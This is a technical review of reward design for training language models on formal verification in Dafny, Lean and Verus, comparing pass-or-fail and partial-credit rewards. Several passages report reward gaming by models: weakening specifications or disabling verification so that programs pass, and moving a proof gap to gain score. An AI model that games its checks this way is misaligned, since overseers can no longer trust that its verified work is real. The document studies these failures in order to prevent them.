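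| Parameters | Verified: fine-tuned only | Verified: verification reward | Verified: subset reward added | Strong: fine-tuned only | Strong: verification reward | Strong: subset reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6 | 92.8 | 65.8 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 30.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 41.6 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 22.1 | 27.0 | 40.4 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 44.7 |
| 7 billion | 53.3 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 49.8 |
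| 14 billion | 62.9 | 92.6 | 85.9 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 55.3 |

With the verification reward, the smallest model's verified rate rose by 59 points, but its share of strong specifications rose by less than three. Yan and colleagues write that this share kept falling during this training, but in their tables the final share is slightly above the fine-tuned model's at every model size. Either way, most of the increase in verified programs came from programs whose specifications were weaker than the reference. The subset reward lowered the verified rate but produced many more strong specifications.

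The improvement partly carried over to harder programs. On 300 synthetic programs that chain several functions together, the largest model's verified rate rose from 8.3 percent after fine-tuning to 14.0 percent after reinforcement learning, and its share of strong specifications rose from 4.7 to 7.7 percent. Its training used the subset reward plus two terms that encourage varied output and limit drift from the starting model.

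Yan and colleagues also looked for postconditions with content absent from all 128 samples of the fine-tuned model. In 128 attempts, their main version of the 3-billion-parameter model produced one for about 8 percent of programs. A version trained without the verification reward produced one for more than 17 percent, which suggests that rewarding the verifier's verdict also made the model less likely to produce ambitious specifications.

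*Re:Form* is therefore evidence that a pass-or-fail reward isn't safe by itself. But it doesn't support partial credit for unfinished proofs either, because both checks behind the subset reward are yes-or-no verdicts from Dafny. The remedy was to require proof of a more demanding claim, which takes a reference specification for every program. Yan and colleagues obtained theirs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet; an alternative is to score specifications against test cases. When the task supplies the specification, the reward can reject any change to it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan's first training run gave zero to programs that verified only because the model had weakened the contract or disabled verification.

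### Starting with tasks the model can solve

A pass-or-fail reward still needs groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. The simplest way to get them is to improve the model before reinforcement learning begins. In *Re:Form*, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's verified rate from 2.5 to 62.9 percent. If all programs were equally difficult, the share of four-attempt groups in which every attempt fails would drop from 90 to 2 percent. Real programs vary in difficulty, so the actual share would be higher. Fine-tuning requires verified examples, which are scarce for languages such as Dafny. Yan and colleagues found only about 1,200 usable programs online and generated most of their data with a language model.

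A curriculum begins with easier tasks and moves to harder ones as the model improves. The easier tasks serve as intermediate steps, so the reward can stay pass-or-fail. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an adaptive version that gives low priority to prompts the model almost always or almost never solves. However, a curriculum delays training on the hardest tasks. If the collection has nothing between the easy tasks and the hard ones, the model may never improve enough to learn from the hard ones.

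### More attempts and dynamic sampling

More attempts per task also make a success more likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, at least one of G attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.01, the chance is 47 percent with 64 attempts and 95 percent with about 300. With the 30-second limit that Ma and colleagues set, 300 attempts could take two and a half hours of verifier time for one task. More attempts do not help if the model cannot solve the task at all.

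Dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), discards every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. Every task in the batch then contributes to the gradient. In the paper's experiments, training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance faster.

The cost depends on the success rate. If the program keeps sampling one task until it has both a success and a failure, the expected number of attempts is

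$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives the value as about 10.11 for p = 0.1 and about 100 for p = 0.01. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a paper on a model for school mathematics, reports that dynamic sampling generated three to nine times more samples per batch. Counting only training steps hides this extra sampling, because each step now includes all the discarded attempts.

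*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling required more computation without guaranteeing better performance on the task. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies a reason that matters for proofs. On a hard task, a correct attempt almost always belongs to a group that also contains wrong attempts, so filtering barely changes the average advantage of correct attempts. A wrong attempt usually belongs to a group in which every attempt failed, where its advantage is zero. Filtering removes those groups, so the remaining wrong attempts all have negative advantages.

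With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 percent, filtering multiplies the average advantage of wrong attempts by about 15 and barely changes that of correct ones. Training then mostly teaches the model to avoid its past mistakes and does less to reinforce its rare successes.

The model also learns nothing from the tasks that dynamic sampling discards, including those where every attempt fails. Two other methods try to recover these failed tasks by adding a correct answer to the group. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages until one attempt succeeds, and if none does, it reuses an earlier correct response to the same prompt. *PVPO* (2025) takes the correct answer from a larger model. Neither method works for a task that no available model has solved. Annotation repair has an advantage because every task comes with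 a reference proof that could be added to the group.

### Splitting a proof into lemmas

A model may rarely complete a long proof even when it can often prove each part. If a proof needs ten lemmas and the model proves each with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it completes the whole proof in about one of every thousand attempts. But eight attempts at a single lemma would almost always include both successes and failures. A proved lemma is also a complete result, unlike a proof obligation in Dafny that depends on an unproved invariant.

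*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits proofs this way in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. The model first proposes lemmas and a proof that they imply the original goal. A tool called quickcheck then tests each lemma on random inputs and rejects the split if it finds a counterexample. In the second stage, the model tries to prove each lemma and revises its proof in response to Lean's error messages.

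Someone still has to decide what makes a good split, and here a graded score returns. For a goal G and lemmas L₁ to L_k, the score is

$$S = v\cdot\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T\log\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}}{d(G)}\right)$$

The factor v is 1 if the lemmas imply the goal and pass quickcheck, and 0 otherwise. The function d counts the logical and program operators in a statement, and T controls how closely the sum approximates the largest count. In one example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, and the score with T = 1 is about 0.54. The operator count is a designer's estimate of difficulty, which Li and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. But it predicted success fairly well on one benchmark, Verina, where a solved problem had a better score than an unsolved one about 90 percent of the time.

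Li and colleagues train the splitting with GRPO on this score. They avoid a pass-or-fail reward for proving the lemmas, because the continuous score would drown out its rare signal. The model instead learns to prove them by imitating successful proofs, some from larger models. The system still uses the strict verdict to test whether a proof is finished, but does not use it alone as a training reward.

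The system proved 62.0 percent of 427 tasks, compared with 23.8 percent for the best of the other systems. The systems did not have equal computing budgets, and most of the gain came from the search procedure and supervised training. On Verina, Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 19.6 percent of the time when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4 percent when GPT-5.2-Pro supplied the lemmas. Reinforcement learning added only 1.1 to 3.2 points to the success rate of the authors' own model, in a single training run.

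The search takes a lot of compute. One run uses up to 128 rounds of splitting and 128 rounds of proof attempts on as many as 32 lemmas. On Verina, a single run solved 29.1 percent of the tasks, and reaching 68.8 percent took 32 runs. Depending on the benchmark, between 45 and 59 percent of the proposed splits failed because Lean rejected the proof that the lemmas imply the goal.

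## Does partial credit help when almost every attempt fails?

Before training, the largest model that Ma and colleagues used solved only 3.1 percent of the held-out annotation repair tasks from SWE-Proof, the collection based on real Python issues. This model is a version of Qwen with 35 billion parameters (35B for short), and GRPO compares eight of its attempts at each task. If every attempt has a 3.1 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all eight fail is

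$$(1 - 0.031)^8 \approx 0.78$$

A pass-or-fail reward would therefore give no signal in about 78 percent of groups. The true share is probably higher, because tasks differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, where the model always solves 3.1 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, 97 percent of groups would contain no success. The table gives both figures for three of the starting points in the experiments.

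| Model and task before training | Success rate | Attempts per group | Groups with no success, if all tasks are equally hard | Groups with no success, if each task is always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, SWE-Proof repair | 3.1% | 8 | 78% | 97% |
| 1.7B, DafnyBench code generation | 13.9% | 4 | 55% | 86% |
| 35B, DafnyBench code generation | 66.1% | 8 | 0.02% | 34% |

Partial credit could help most in the first row. But the only controlled comparison with a pass-or-fail reward used the 35B model on DafnyBench, where the model could already solve about two thirds of the tasks.

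### How much signal mathematics training loses

He et al. measured this loss in mathematics, where a program checks the final answer and the reward is 1 or 0. They trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on problems of medium difficulty, using a group of eight attempts at each problem. Depending on the model, 28 to 45 percent of groups gave no signal because all their rewards were identical. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, all eight attempts were wrong in 24.8 percent of groups and right in another 15.2 percent.

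Across 245 training configurations, the share of groups made up of identical failures in the first 100 steps correlated at −0.785 with final accuracy. The configurations also differed in model size and problem difficulty, so the correlation doesn't measure how much these groups lower final accuracy. A weak model produces more of them and would end with a lower score anyway.

Their method of adding artificial rewards to a group's statistics, which never ranks one failure above another, provides better evidence. Applying it only to groups in which every attempt failed raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.6 to 63.2 percent. Accuracy reached 67.2 percent when the method was also applied to groups in which every attempt was correct. A model can therefore learn something from a group of failures without partial credit.

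He and colleagues also compared ways of handling groups without variation on a 7-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO reached 65.0 percent on the MATH benchmark, and discarding these groups raised that to 67.1 percent. Dynamic sampling, which replaces them with mixed groups, reached 68.3 percent but generated 1.8 times as many attempts. Artificial rewards reached 74.1 percent without extra attempts. A graded reward's lead over plain GRPO may therefore shrink when the pass-or-fail baseline uses one of these methods.

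### Small differences, full-sized advantages

Partial credit restores the signal as soon as one failed attempt scores differently from the rest. Suppose three attempts score a and the fourth scores slightly more, a + δ. The mean is a + δ/4, so the best attempt is 3δ/4 above it and the others are δ/4 below. The population standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac14\left[\left(\tfrac{3\delta}{4}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{\delta}{4}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt3}{4}\,\delta$$

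and the advantage of the best attempt is

$$\frac{3\delta/4}{\sqrt3\,\delta/4} = \sqrt3 \approx 1.73$$

The gap δ cancels, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. In a group of eight, the leading attempt's advantage is √7, or about 2.65. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, derives the same effect with the sample standard deviation, which gives 2.47 for eight attempts and 1.5 for four. It also shows that the squared advantages in a group have the same sum whenever the rewards vary. A group of failures with nearly identical rewards therefore has as much weight in training as a group that contains a proof.

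GRPO amplifies differences in score, which is useful if the attempt with the higher score really is better. If the difference is a scoring error, GRPO amplifies it just as strongly. For example, four failed programs might differ only in their variable names, with the same six of eight postconditions provable in each. If the solver times out on one of the six in three of the programs, the scores are 0.625, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.75. The program that avoided the timeout by luck gets an advantage of +1.73, which reinforces its choice of variable names.

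*RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for language-model agents, proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards vary little. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results when the reward was graded and noisy, but made little difference when it was sparse and noise-free. The obligation ratio is graded, but it should be less noisy than a learned reward because only timeouts can make a given program's score vary. Systematic errors are a greater concern than noise. In the logged repair episode, the third attempt gained 0.33 by moving a gap in the proof into a failed assertion, and GRPO would reinforce that change as if it were progress.

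One alternative is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which preserves the size of the differences. If the best failure in one group leads by 0.1 and a proof in another leads by 3, the proof's advantage is then 30 times as large. But all-failed groups, which partial credit was meant to make useful for training, then have much less influence on the update.

### The controlled comparison on DafnyBench

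Ma and colleagues trained the 35B model on DafnyBench twice, once with their graded reward and once with a pass-or-fail reward. Both runs used the same environment, hyperparameters, number of steps and number of episodes per step. A third version learned to imitate the reference proofs, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the held-out verified rate, with the number of tasks in brackets. This rate is the share of unseen tasks whose final submission passes both the verifier and the integrity audit.

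| Training | Code generation (124 tasks) | Annotation repair (129 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% (82) | 67.4% (87) |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% (66) | 60.9% (about 79) |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% (88) | 75.2% (97) |
| Graded reward | 93.5% (116) | 76.7% (99) |

On annotation repair, the graded reward led to two more solved tasks than the pass-or-fail reward, which could easily be chance. On code generation, it led to 28 more, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. With this many tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly five points, so the choice of test tasks can't explain the gap.

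A likely reason for the small gap on repair is that most DafnyBench repair tasks have no hidden probes after filtering, so their graded reward is often close to a pass-or-fail reward. The small gap isn't a ceiling effect, since Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95.4 percent of the same tasks.

Ma and colleagues say the graded reward did better on code generation because it can rank attempts in a group where all of them fail, while a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal there. This is plausible, but the starting success rates don't explain why the effect should differ so much between code generation and repair. The untrained model solved about two thirds of the tasks in both, and the pass-or-fail reward then added ten tasks on repair and only six on code generation. The explanation would work if code generation had many more tasks that the model never solved in eight attempts, while success on repair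 was more evenly spread. The share of all-failed groups in each run would settle this, but Ma and colleagues give only the overall success rates.

Differences between the frozen models that rewrite the annotations can't account for most of the gap. Each code-generation run used a frozen model trained with the same kind of reward as the run itself. When Ma and colleagues removed the frozen model from the graded run, the run still solved 110 tasks (88.7 percent, down from 93.5 percent). That is 22 more than the pass-or-fail run solved with its frozen model.

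The penalties are harder to rule out. In the pass-or-fail run, a program that changes its specification or assumes what it should prove scores 0, like any other failure. In the graded run, it loses 1 or 3 points. Suppose three programs fail without doing either and score 0.5 each, while a fourth, with the same obligation ratio, weakens its specification and scores −0.5. The first three get advantages of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, so the model learns to leave the specification alone but not which failed proof is better.

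Learning to pass the audit could add many solved tasks. Untrained models of different sizes failed the audit in 10 to 45 percent of their DafnyBench submissions, and the 35B model's failure rate fell to nearly zero during training. The comparison therefore tests the whole graded score against a pass-or-fail reward. Isolating the effect of partial credit would require a third run that keeps the penalties and the bonus for verifying but drops the obligation ratio.

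Ma and colleagues evaluated each run every five steps on the held-out tasks and reported the best checkpoint. This makes the trained models look better than they would on fresh tasks, and the untrained model gets no such benefit. In another of their experiments, a run with no significant trend varied between 60.6 and 68.8 percent over eight evaluations, and choosing the best one gave a gain of 6.4 points over the start. Both rewards in the DafnyBench comparison had the same advantage, so it can't explain the 28-task difference between them, but it makes the two-task difference on repair even less meaningful.

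The result comes from a single preprint, which gives one figure for each reward and no spread across repeated runs. A 35B run takes about a week on 32 GPUs, so repeating it is expensive. The comparison also covers only the largest model. The graded reward improved smaller models too, but without a pass-or-fail run beside it:

| Model | Code generation, before → after | Annotation repair, before → after |
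|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 13.9% → 27.0% | 10.5% → 22.6% |
| 4B | 43.4% → 52.5% | 26.6% → 51.6% |
| 8B | 43.4% → 53.3% | 38.7% → 53.2% |
| 14B | 41.8% → 50.0% | 36.3% → 51.6% |
| 35B | 66.1% → 93.5% | 67.4% → 76.7% |

The 1.7B model failed most often before training, so it would have been a better model for testing partial credit than the 35B model. It would also have needed much less compute, since the smaller models train on eight GPUs in a day or two.

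### From 3.1 to 68.8 percent on SWE-Proof

SWE-Proof repair comes closest to a setting where almost every attempt fails. With the graded reward, the 35B model's held-out rate rose from 3.1 to 68.8 percent. These percentages match 2 and 44 out of 64, but the held-out set has 58 tasks, so the exact counts are uncertain. Ma and colleagues call this their clearest evidence that partial credit lets training progress when almost nothing verifies.

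Much of the improvement came from what the model did after a failed submission. In the first quarter of the run's held-out episodes, the first submission verified 0.7 percent of the time, and the model recovered from a failed first submission in 9.1 percent of cases. In the last quarter, these rates rose to 19.4 and 48.8 percent. The model also gave up less often after a failed submission, in 15 percent of cases at first and less than 1 percent by the end.

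But Ma and colleagues don't report a pass-or-fail run on SWE-Proof, so nobody knows how far the model would have got without partial credit. It could still have learned something, because if 78 percent of groups contain no success, 22 percent contain at least one. A 35B training step covers 16 to 32 tasks, so a pass-or-fail run would start with roughly four to seven useful groups per step, or fewer if the successes came from a handful of easy tasks. Each success that the model learned from would make the next one more likely. Partial credit may have been necessary for the model to learn, or it may only have sped up the first part of training.

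The same graded reward was not enough on its own for smaller models to learn this task. The 1.7B model never solved a held-out task. The 4B, 8B and 14B models peaked between 1.7 and 3.4 percent, which is one or two tasks, and all three ended at zero. Ma and colleagues extended the 14B run to 120 steps without improvement. Model size may not be the only reason, since the smaller models also had four attempts per task instead of eight, and at most half as many tokens per response. The median reference program in SWE-Proof has 135 lines, so the token limit could matter.

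Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that never succeeds at its task at the start of training. The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Plain reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods meant for rare rewards, two of which give credit for intermediate steps.

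The two step-level methods estimate a step's value by completing the answer several times and counting how often it is right. If no completion succeeds, every step has a value of zero. An obligation ratio avoids this problem because the verifier can discharge some obligations even in a program that fails. However, Prakash and Buvanesh also tried completing the answers with stronger models that could already solve the task. About half of the steps then received a non-zero signal, but the trained model still failed and often produced repeated characters or words. A varied reward can therefore be useless if it doesn't point towards something the model can do.

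Adding easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. The choice of easy graphs mattered, because on graphs with only two branches the model learned to try two branches and then guess, and on graphs with very short branches it learned a lookup that didn't carry over. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a small graph that the model could already solve about 20 percent of the time, all four methods worked. These results support starting with easier tasks, although finding a path in a graph is very different from writing a proof.

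### When the reward rose and the verified rate fell

Before settling on GRPO, Ma and colleagues tried an actor-critic method on DafnyBench code generation with the 35B model. This method uses the predictions of a second network, the critic, in place of GRPO's group mean. They used the same reward as in the successful runs. The average training reward went up, but the held-out verified rate went down.

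Ma and colleagues blame the shape of the score, which combines a graded term, the obligation ratio, with two large penalties. The critic can predict the penalties from surface features of a program, such as a statement that the verifier assumes without proof. The ratio is much harder to predict because it depends on what the solver can prove. In their account, the critic learned to predict the penalties but learned little about the ratio, so the advantages mostly reflected whether a submission had avoided a penalty.

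A model can raise its average score considerably this way without proving anything more. If 30 percent of its submissions weaken the specification and it stops doing so, removing the penalty of 1 from each raises the average by 0.3, even if they all still fail. That explains how the reward could rise without more proofs, but not why the verified rate fell. Ma and colleagues give no figures for these runs, and they didn't try the method with a pass-or-fail reward, so the critic itself may have been part of the problem.

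In the GRPO runs, training reward and held-out verified rate rose together. When no attempt in a GRPO group incurs a penalty, the obligation ratio determines the ranking. The average reward alone would have made the actor-critic run look like a success, which is a reason to monitor complete proofs separately during training.

### New languages and repository patches

The models trained with partial credit also improved on three sets of tasks that Ma and colleagues kept out of training. These are the Dafny, Nagini and Verus versions of HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems. The Dafny and Verus tests used the 35B models trained on DafnyBench, and the Nagini tests used those trained on SWE-Proof.

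| Test set | Task | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Code generation | 67.9% | 92.4% | below 0.001 |
| Dafny | Repair | 54.5% | 70.0% | 0.018 |
| Nagini | Code generation | 40.7% | 54.4% | 0.063 |
| Nagini | Repair | 23.1% | 36.4% | 0.070 |
| Verus | Code generation | 17.2% | 36.6% | 0.003 |
| Verus | Repair | 9.5% | 13.1% | 0.46 |

Neither Rust nor its verifier, Verus, appeared in training, so the rise from 17.2 to 36.6 percent suggests that the model learned more than the idioms of Dafny. Some of the improvement comes from better use of the environment, since the untrained model submitted nothing in 2 to 13 percent of episodes, depending on the test set and task, while the trained model always submitted something. All six comparisons are with the untrained model, so they show that the training carried over, but not that partial credit was responsible.

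In the last experiment, the model had to fix the Python project as well as write a verified Nagini program. Each patch was graded on the project's own tests, which the model never saw. With the frozen annotation model, the number of held-out issues resolved rose from 65 to 79 of 109 (59.6 to 72.5 percent), and the share of episodes with a verified program rose from 76.1 to 88.1 percent. Without the annotation model, the best resolve rate was 68.8 percent, up from 62.4, but the eight evaluations showed no significant trend.

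The tests are a useful outside check because they run on the actual project, while the verifier checks only a model of it. But in this experiment the patch also received partial credit based on tests. The reward included the share of failing tests the patch fixed, minus the share of passing tests it broke, plus a bonus of 3 for resolving the issue. The increase in resolved issues may therefore be due more to the test-based reward than to the reward for proof obligations.

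### Credit for single proof steps in Lean

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tested a finer kind of partial credit on mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic containing that error and all later ones get −0.1. In a complete proof, every tactic gets 1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from each tactic's value and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token.

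If every attempt in a group fails, the GRPO advantage and the success rate are both zero, so sound tactics have an advantage of −0.05 and other tactics −0.1. Training discourages both, but penalises the sound ones half as much. The gap stays at 0.05 because it isn't divided by a standard deviation. This avoids the amplification that occurs with a group-normalised obligation ratio, but the signal is much weaker.

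Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on MiniF2F and ProofNet, two collections of formal mathematics problems. With 32 attempts per problem, adding tactic credit to the pass-or-fail reward increased the share of problems solved by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. With 64 attempts, the gain was between 0 and 1.3 points. Tactic credit alone did no better than both rewards together in any comparison they report.

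Kim and Yun also tested a version that gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, so that sound steps earned nothing extra, which helps isolate the effect of partial credit. On MiniF2F, rewarding sound steps made no clear difference. The equal-penalty version solved 57.7 percent of problems with 32 attempts and 58.7 percent with 64, compared with 57.1 and 59.2 percent for the version that favoured sound steps. On ProofNet, where the models solve fewer than one problem in five, rewarding sound steps raised the share of problems solved by about one point, from 17.6 to 18.6 percent with 32 attempts and from 18.1 to 19.0 percent with 64. This fits the idea that partial credit matters more when proofs are rare, but the evidence is weak because the standard deviations are between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

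## Does a higher score mean the program is closer to a proof?

Partial credit helps training only if failed attempts with higher scores are better starting points for reaching a proof. "Closer to a proof" can mean that fewer edits remain or that the model is more likely to finish from there. A score can misrank attempts in both senses even when the model isn't exploiting the score. GRPO turns even a tiny gap in score into a full-sized advantage, so a wrong ranking harms the policy as much as a correct one would help it.

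### The same score for `true`, `false` and a nearly finished invariant

Suppose a reward pays one third for each of the summing loop's three obligations: entry, preservation and exit.

| Candidate invariant for `Sum` | Entry | Preservation | Exit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | proved | proved | fails | 2/3 |
| false | fails | proved | proved | 2/3 |
| s = i(i−1)/2 | proved | proved | fails | 2/3 |
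| 0 ≤ i < n and s = i(i−1)/2 | fails | fails | proved | 1/3 |
| 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = i(i−1)/2 | proved | proved | proved | 1 |

The invariant `true` holds in every state, so entry and preservation are trivial, but it doesn't constrain s when the loop stops. The invariant `false` holds in no state, so it fails on entry. The other two obligations have the invariant as a premise, and anything follows from `false`, so both are vacuously true. The formula for s needs only one more clause, the bounds on i, to complete the proof.

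The fourth candidate differs from the correct invariant only in having < in place of ≤. It fails on entry when n = 0, and the last iteration breaks it by raising i to n. The exit obligation passes only because i < n contradicts i ≥ n. The candidate scores half as much as `true`. In a GRPO group of the four failures, its advantage is −1.73, and the others have +0.58 each. The policy therefore moves away from an invariant with a one-character mistake and towards `true` and `false` as strongly as towards the formula for s.

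No choice of weights for the three obligations can separate `true` from the formula for s, because they pass and fail the same ones. Telling them apart requires more information, such as hidden probes, which give credit for the running sum. Weights also can't remove the conflict between the entry and exit obligations. Weakening an invariant makes entry easier to prove and exit harder, and strengthening it does the reverse, so a model can replace one failure with another without getting closer to a proof.

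### How weights decide the order

When two attempts fail different obligations, which one ranks higher can depend on the weights. Suppose a code-generation task has three postconditions, two safety checks and one termination check. Candidate A proves both safety checks and termination, but none of the postconditions. Candidate B proves two postconditions and termination, but neither safety check.

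| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count of obligations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over categories, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Average over categories, code-generation weights | 0.43 | 0.52 |

With the published weights of 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for safety and 0.25 for termination, B's score is (1·⅔ + 0.5·0 + 0.25·1)/1.75, or 0.52. B leads whenever the weight for postconditions is more than 1.5 times the weight for safety checks.

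Ma and colleagues chose unequal weights because of a misranking of this kind. They write that on DafnyBench code generation, equal weights give a program with trivial invariants and no proved postcondition about the same score as one that proves the postcondition for a simple case. GRPO's advantage then pushes training in the wrong direction. They say that the way the weights rank programs matters more than their exact values, and that their unequal weights remove the problem. But they report no training run with equal weights, so the size of the effect is unknown.

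Good weights make the ranking right more often, but not always. Candidate A may be a correct program that lacks one loop invariant, from which all three postconditions would follow, while candidate B may read past the end of an array and need new code. A could equally be a program that returns a constant, and B a correct program with one bound missing from an invariant. The obligation ratio is the same in both cases. B's two postconditions may also depend on its failed safety checks.

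### Many easy tests and a few hard ones

Researchers have studied the pull of easy items most closely for unit tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, analysed rewards that add up a weight w_j for every test j that a program passes. Let p_ij be 1 if attempt i passes test j and 0 otherwise, and let ρ_j be the share of attempts that pass it. The average reward is then the sum of w_j ρ_j over all tests, and subtracting it from the reward of attempt i gives

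$$r_i - \bar r = \sum_j w_j\,(p_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

Wang and colleagues argue that easy tests dominate the average because there are so many of them. An attempt scores above average mainly by passing more easy tests, and progress on a hard test adds little. They call this *cardinality bias*. In TACO, a collection of programming problems, they measured how often Qwen3-8B passed each test before training. For 53 percent of problems, more than 90 percent of the tests had a pass rate above 80 percent. The figures were similar for two other collections, and training made the imbalance worse as tests of medium difficulty became easy.

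Easy tests distort the ranking only when some attempts fail them. If every attempt passes a test, p_ij and ρ_j are both 1 and the test drops out of the formula, whatever its weight. Suppose a suite has 100 tests with a pass rate of 95 percent and 10 with a pass rate of 20 percent. If the outcomes are independent, the easy tests add 100·0.95·0.05 = 4.75 to the variance of the number passed, and the hard tests add 10·0.2·0.8 = 1.6. About three quarters of the variance comes from tests the model almost always passes.

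Giving hard tests more weight may not be enough. Wang and colleagues compare two failed programs on this suite:

| Reward | 90 easy tests and no hard ones | 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Weighted by difficulty and corrected for number | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The difficulty weight is e^(−2ρ), which makes a hard test worth about 4.5 easy ones. The easy tests outnumber the hard ones ten to one, so they still win. The correction in their method, VeRPO, divides each weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate:

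$$w'_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_j-\rho_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here α sets the preference for hard tests, σ sets how close two pass rates must be to count as similar, and δ prevents division by very small numbers. In the example, \(\hat N\) is about 100 for an easy test and 10 for a hard one, so the easy tests together weigh about as much as one easy test would alone.

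The correction can also change the sign of an advantage. Suppose the suite has 100 easy tests and one hard one, and the average attempt passes 95 of the easy tests. An attempt that passes the hard test but only 90 easy ones scores 0.21 below the group average with difficulty weights alone, because it passes fewer easy tests than average. The correction raises its score to 0.53 above the average.

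VeRPO combines the corrected score with a pass-or-fail reward for the whole suite. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards, allowing up to four tries per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the three hardest test sets.

| Reward in training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, standard GRPO | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
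| Pass or fail, VeRPO's version | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Share of tests alone | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Share of tests, plus pass or fail | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Corrected score alone | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Corrected score, plus pass or fail | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Rewarding only the share of tests passed did worse than a pass-or-fail reward on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, although it left far fewer groups without a signal. Adding a reward for complete success brought it above standard GRPO on all five test sets. The second row is a fairer baseline, because VeRPO's pass-or-fail reward also gives more reward to solutions found in fewer tries. Against that baseline, uncorrected partial credit gained at most 1.4 points and lost slightly on one test set. The correction then added another 4.7 points on Codeforces. Partial credit therefore helped mainly once easy tests no longer dominated it,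 though Wang and colleagues give only one figure for each reward.

### From tests to proof obligations

Averaging within categories partly protects the obligation ratio from this bias, but the bias remains inside each category. Suppose a specification has eight postconditions, the median for SWE-Proof. Seven state simple facts, such as the length of a list, and the eighth defines the list's contents. An attempt that proves only the seven simple ones gets 7/8 for the category. An attempt that proves the hard one and four simple ones gets 5/8, although it may have solved the main problem.

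VeRPO's correction could in principle apply here, because every attempt at a task faces the same obligations. The environment would have to track each obligation separately, whereas Ma and colleagues only count the failures in each category. The pass rates would also be rough estimates, since a group contains only four or eight episodes.

A more serious difference is that a proved obligation may rest on a false assumption, whereas a passed test is a fact about the program whatever happens on the other tests. An obligation may also pass only rarely because the solver usually runs out of time on it, and VeRPO's weights would then give the largest reward to a run in which the solver happened to finish. Nobody appears to have tried the correction on proof obligations, or measured whether their pass rates are as lopsided as those of unit tests.

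### Choosing between unfinished proofs in a search

Systems that search for proofs also have to rank unfinished ones. A ranking mistake does less harm during search than in training, because it only wastes computing time. The verifier still checks the final program, and the model's parameters don't change.

*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write proof annotations for Rust programs. When several candidates fail, it gives the highest rank to the one with the most verified functions, counting each loop as a function, and breaks ties by the number of errors. It proved 137 of 150 tasks, compared with 67 for direct prompting of GPT-4o. These results are for the whole system, including its specialised repair prompts, so they don't measure how good the ranking is.

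Two AutoVerus examples show the ranking's limits. In one, the program had four loops, and Verus verified everything in the top-ranked candidate except the last loop. That loop's invariants lacked the bound N < 1000, so Verus reported possible arithmetic overflow. A lower-ranked candidate had the bound but lacked an invariant about the length of an array, which caused errors in two loops. Neither candidate verified, but merging their invariants gave a complete proof. AutoVerus found this proof because it keeps lower-ranked candidates and tries merging them with the best one. A reward based on the same ranking would have discouraged producing the candidate that supplied the missing bound.

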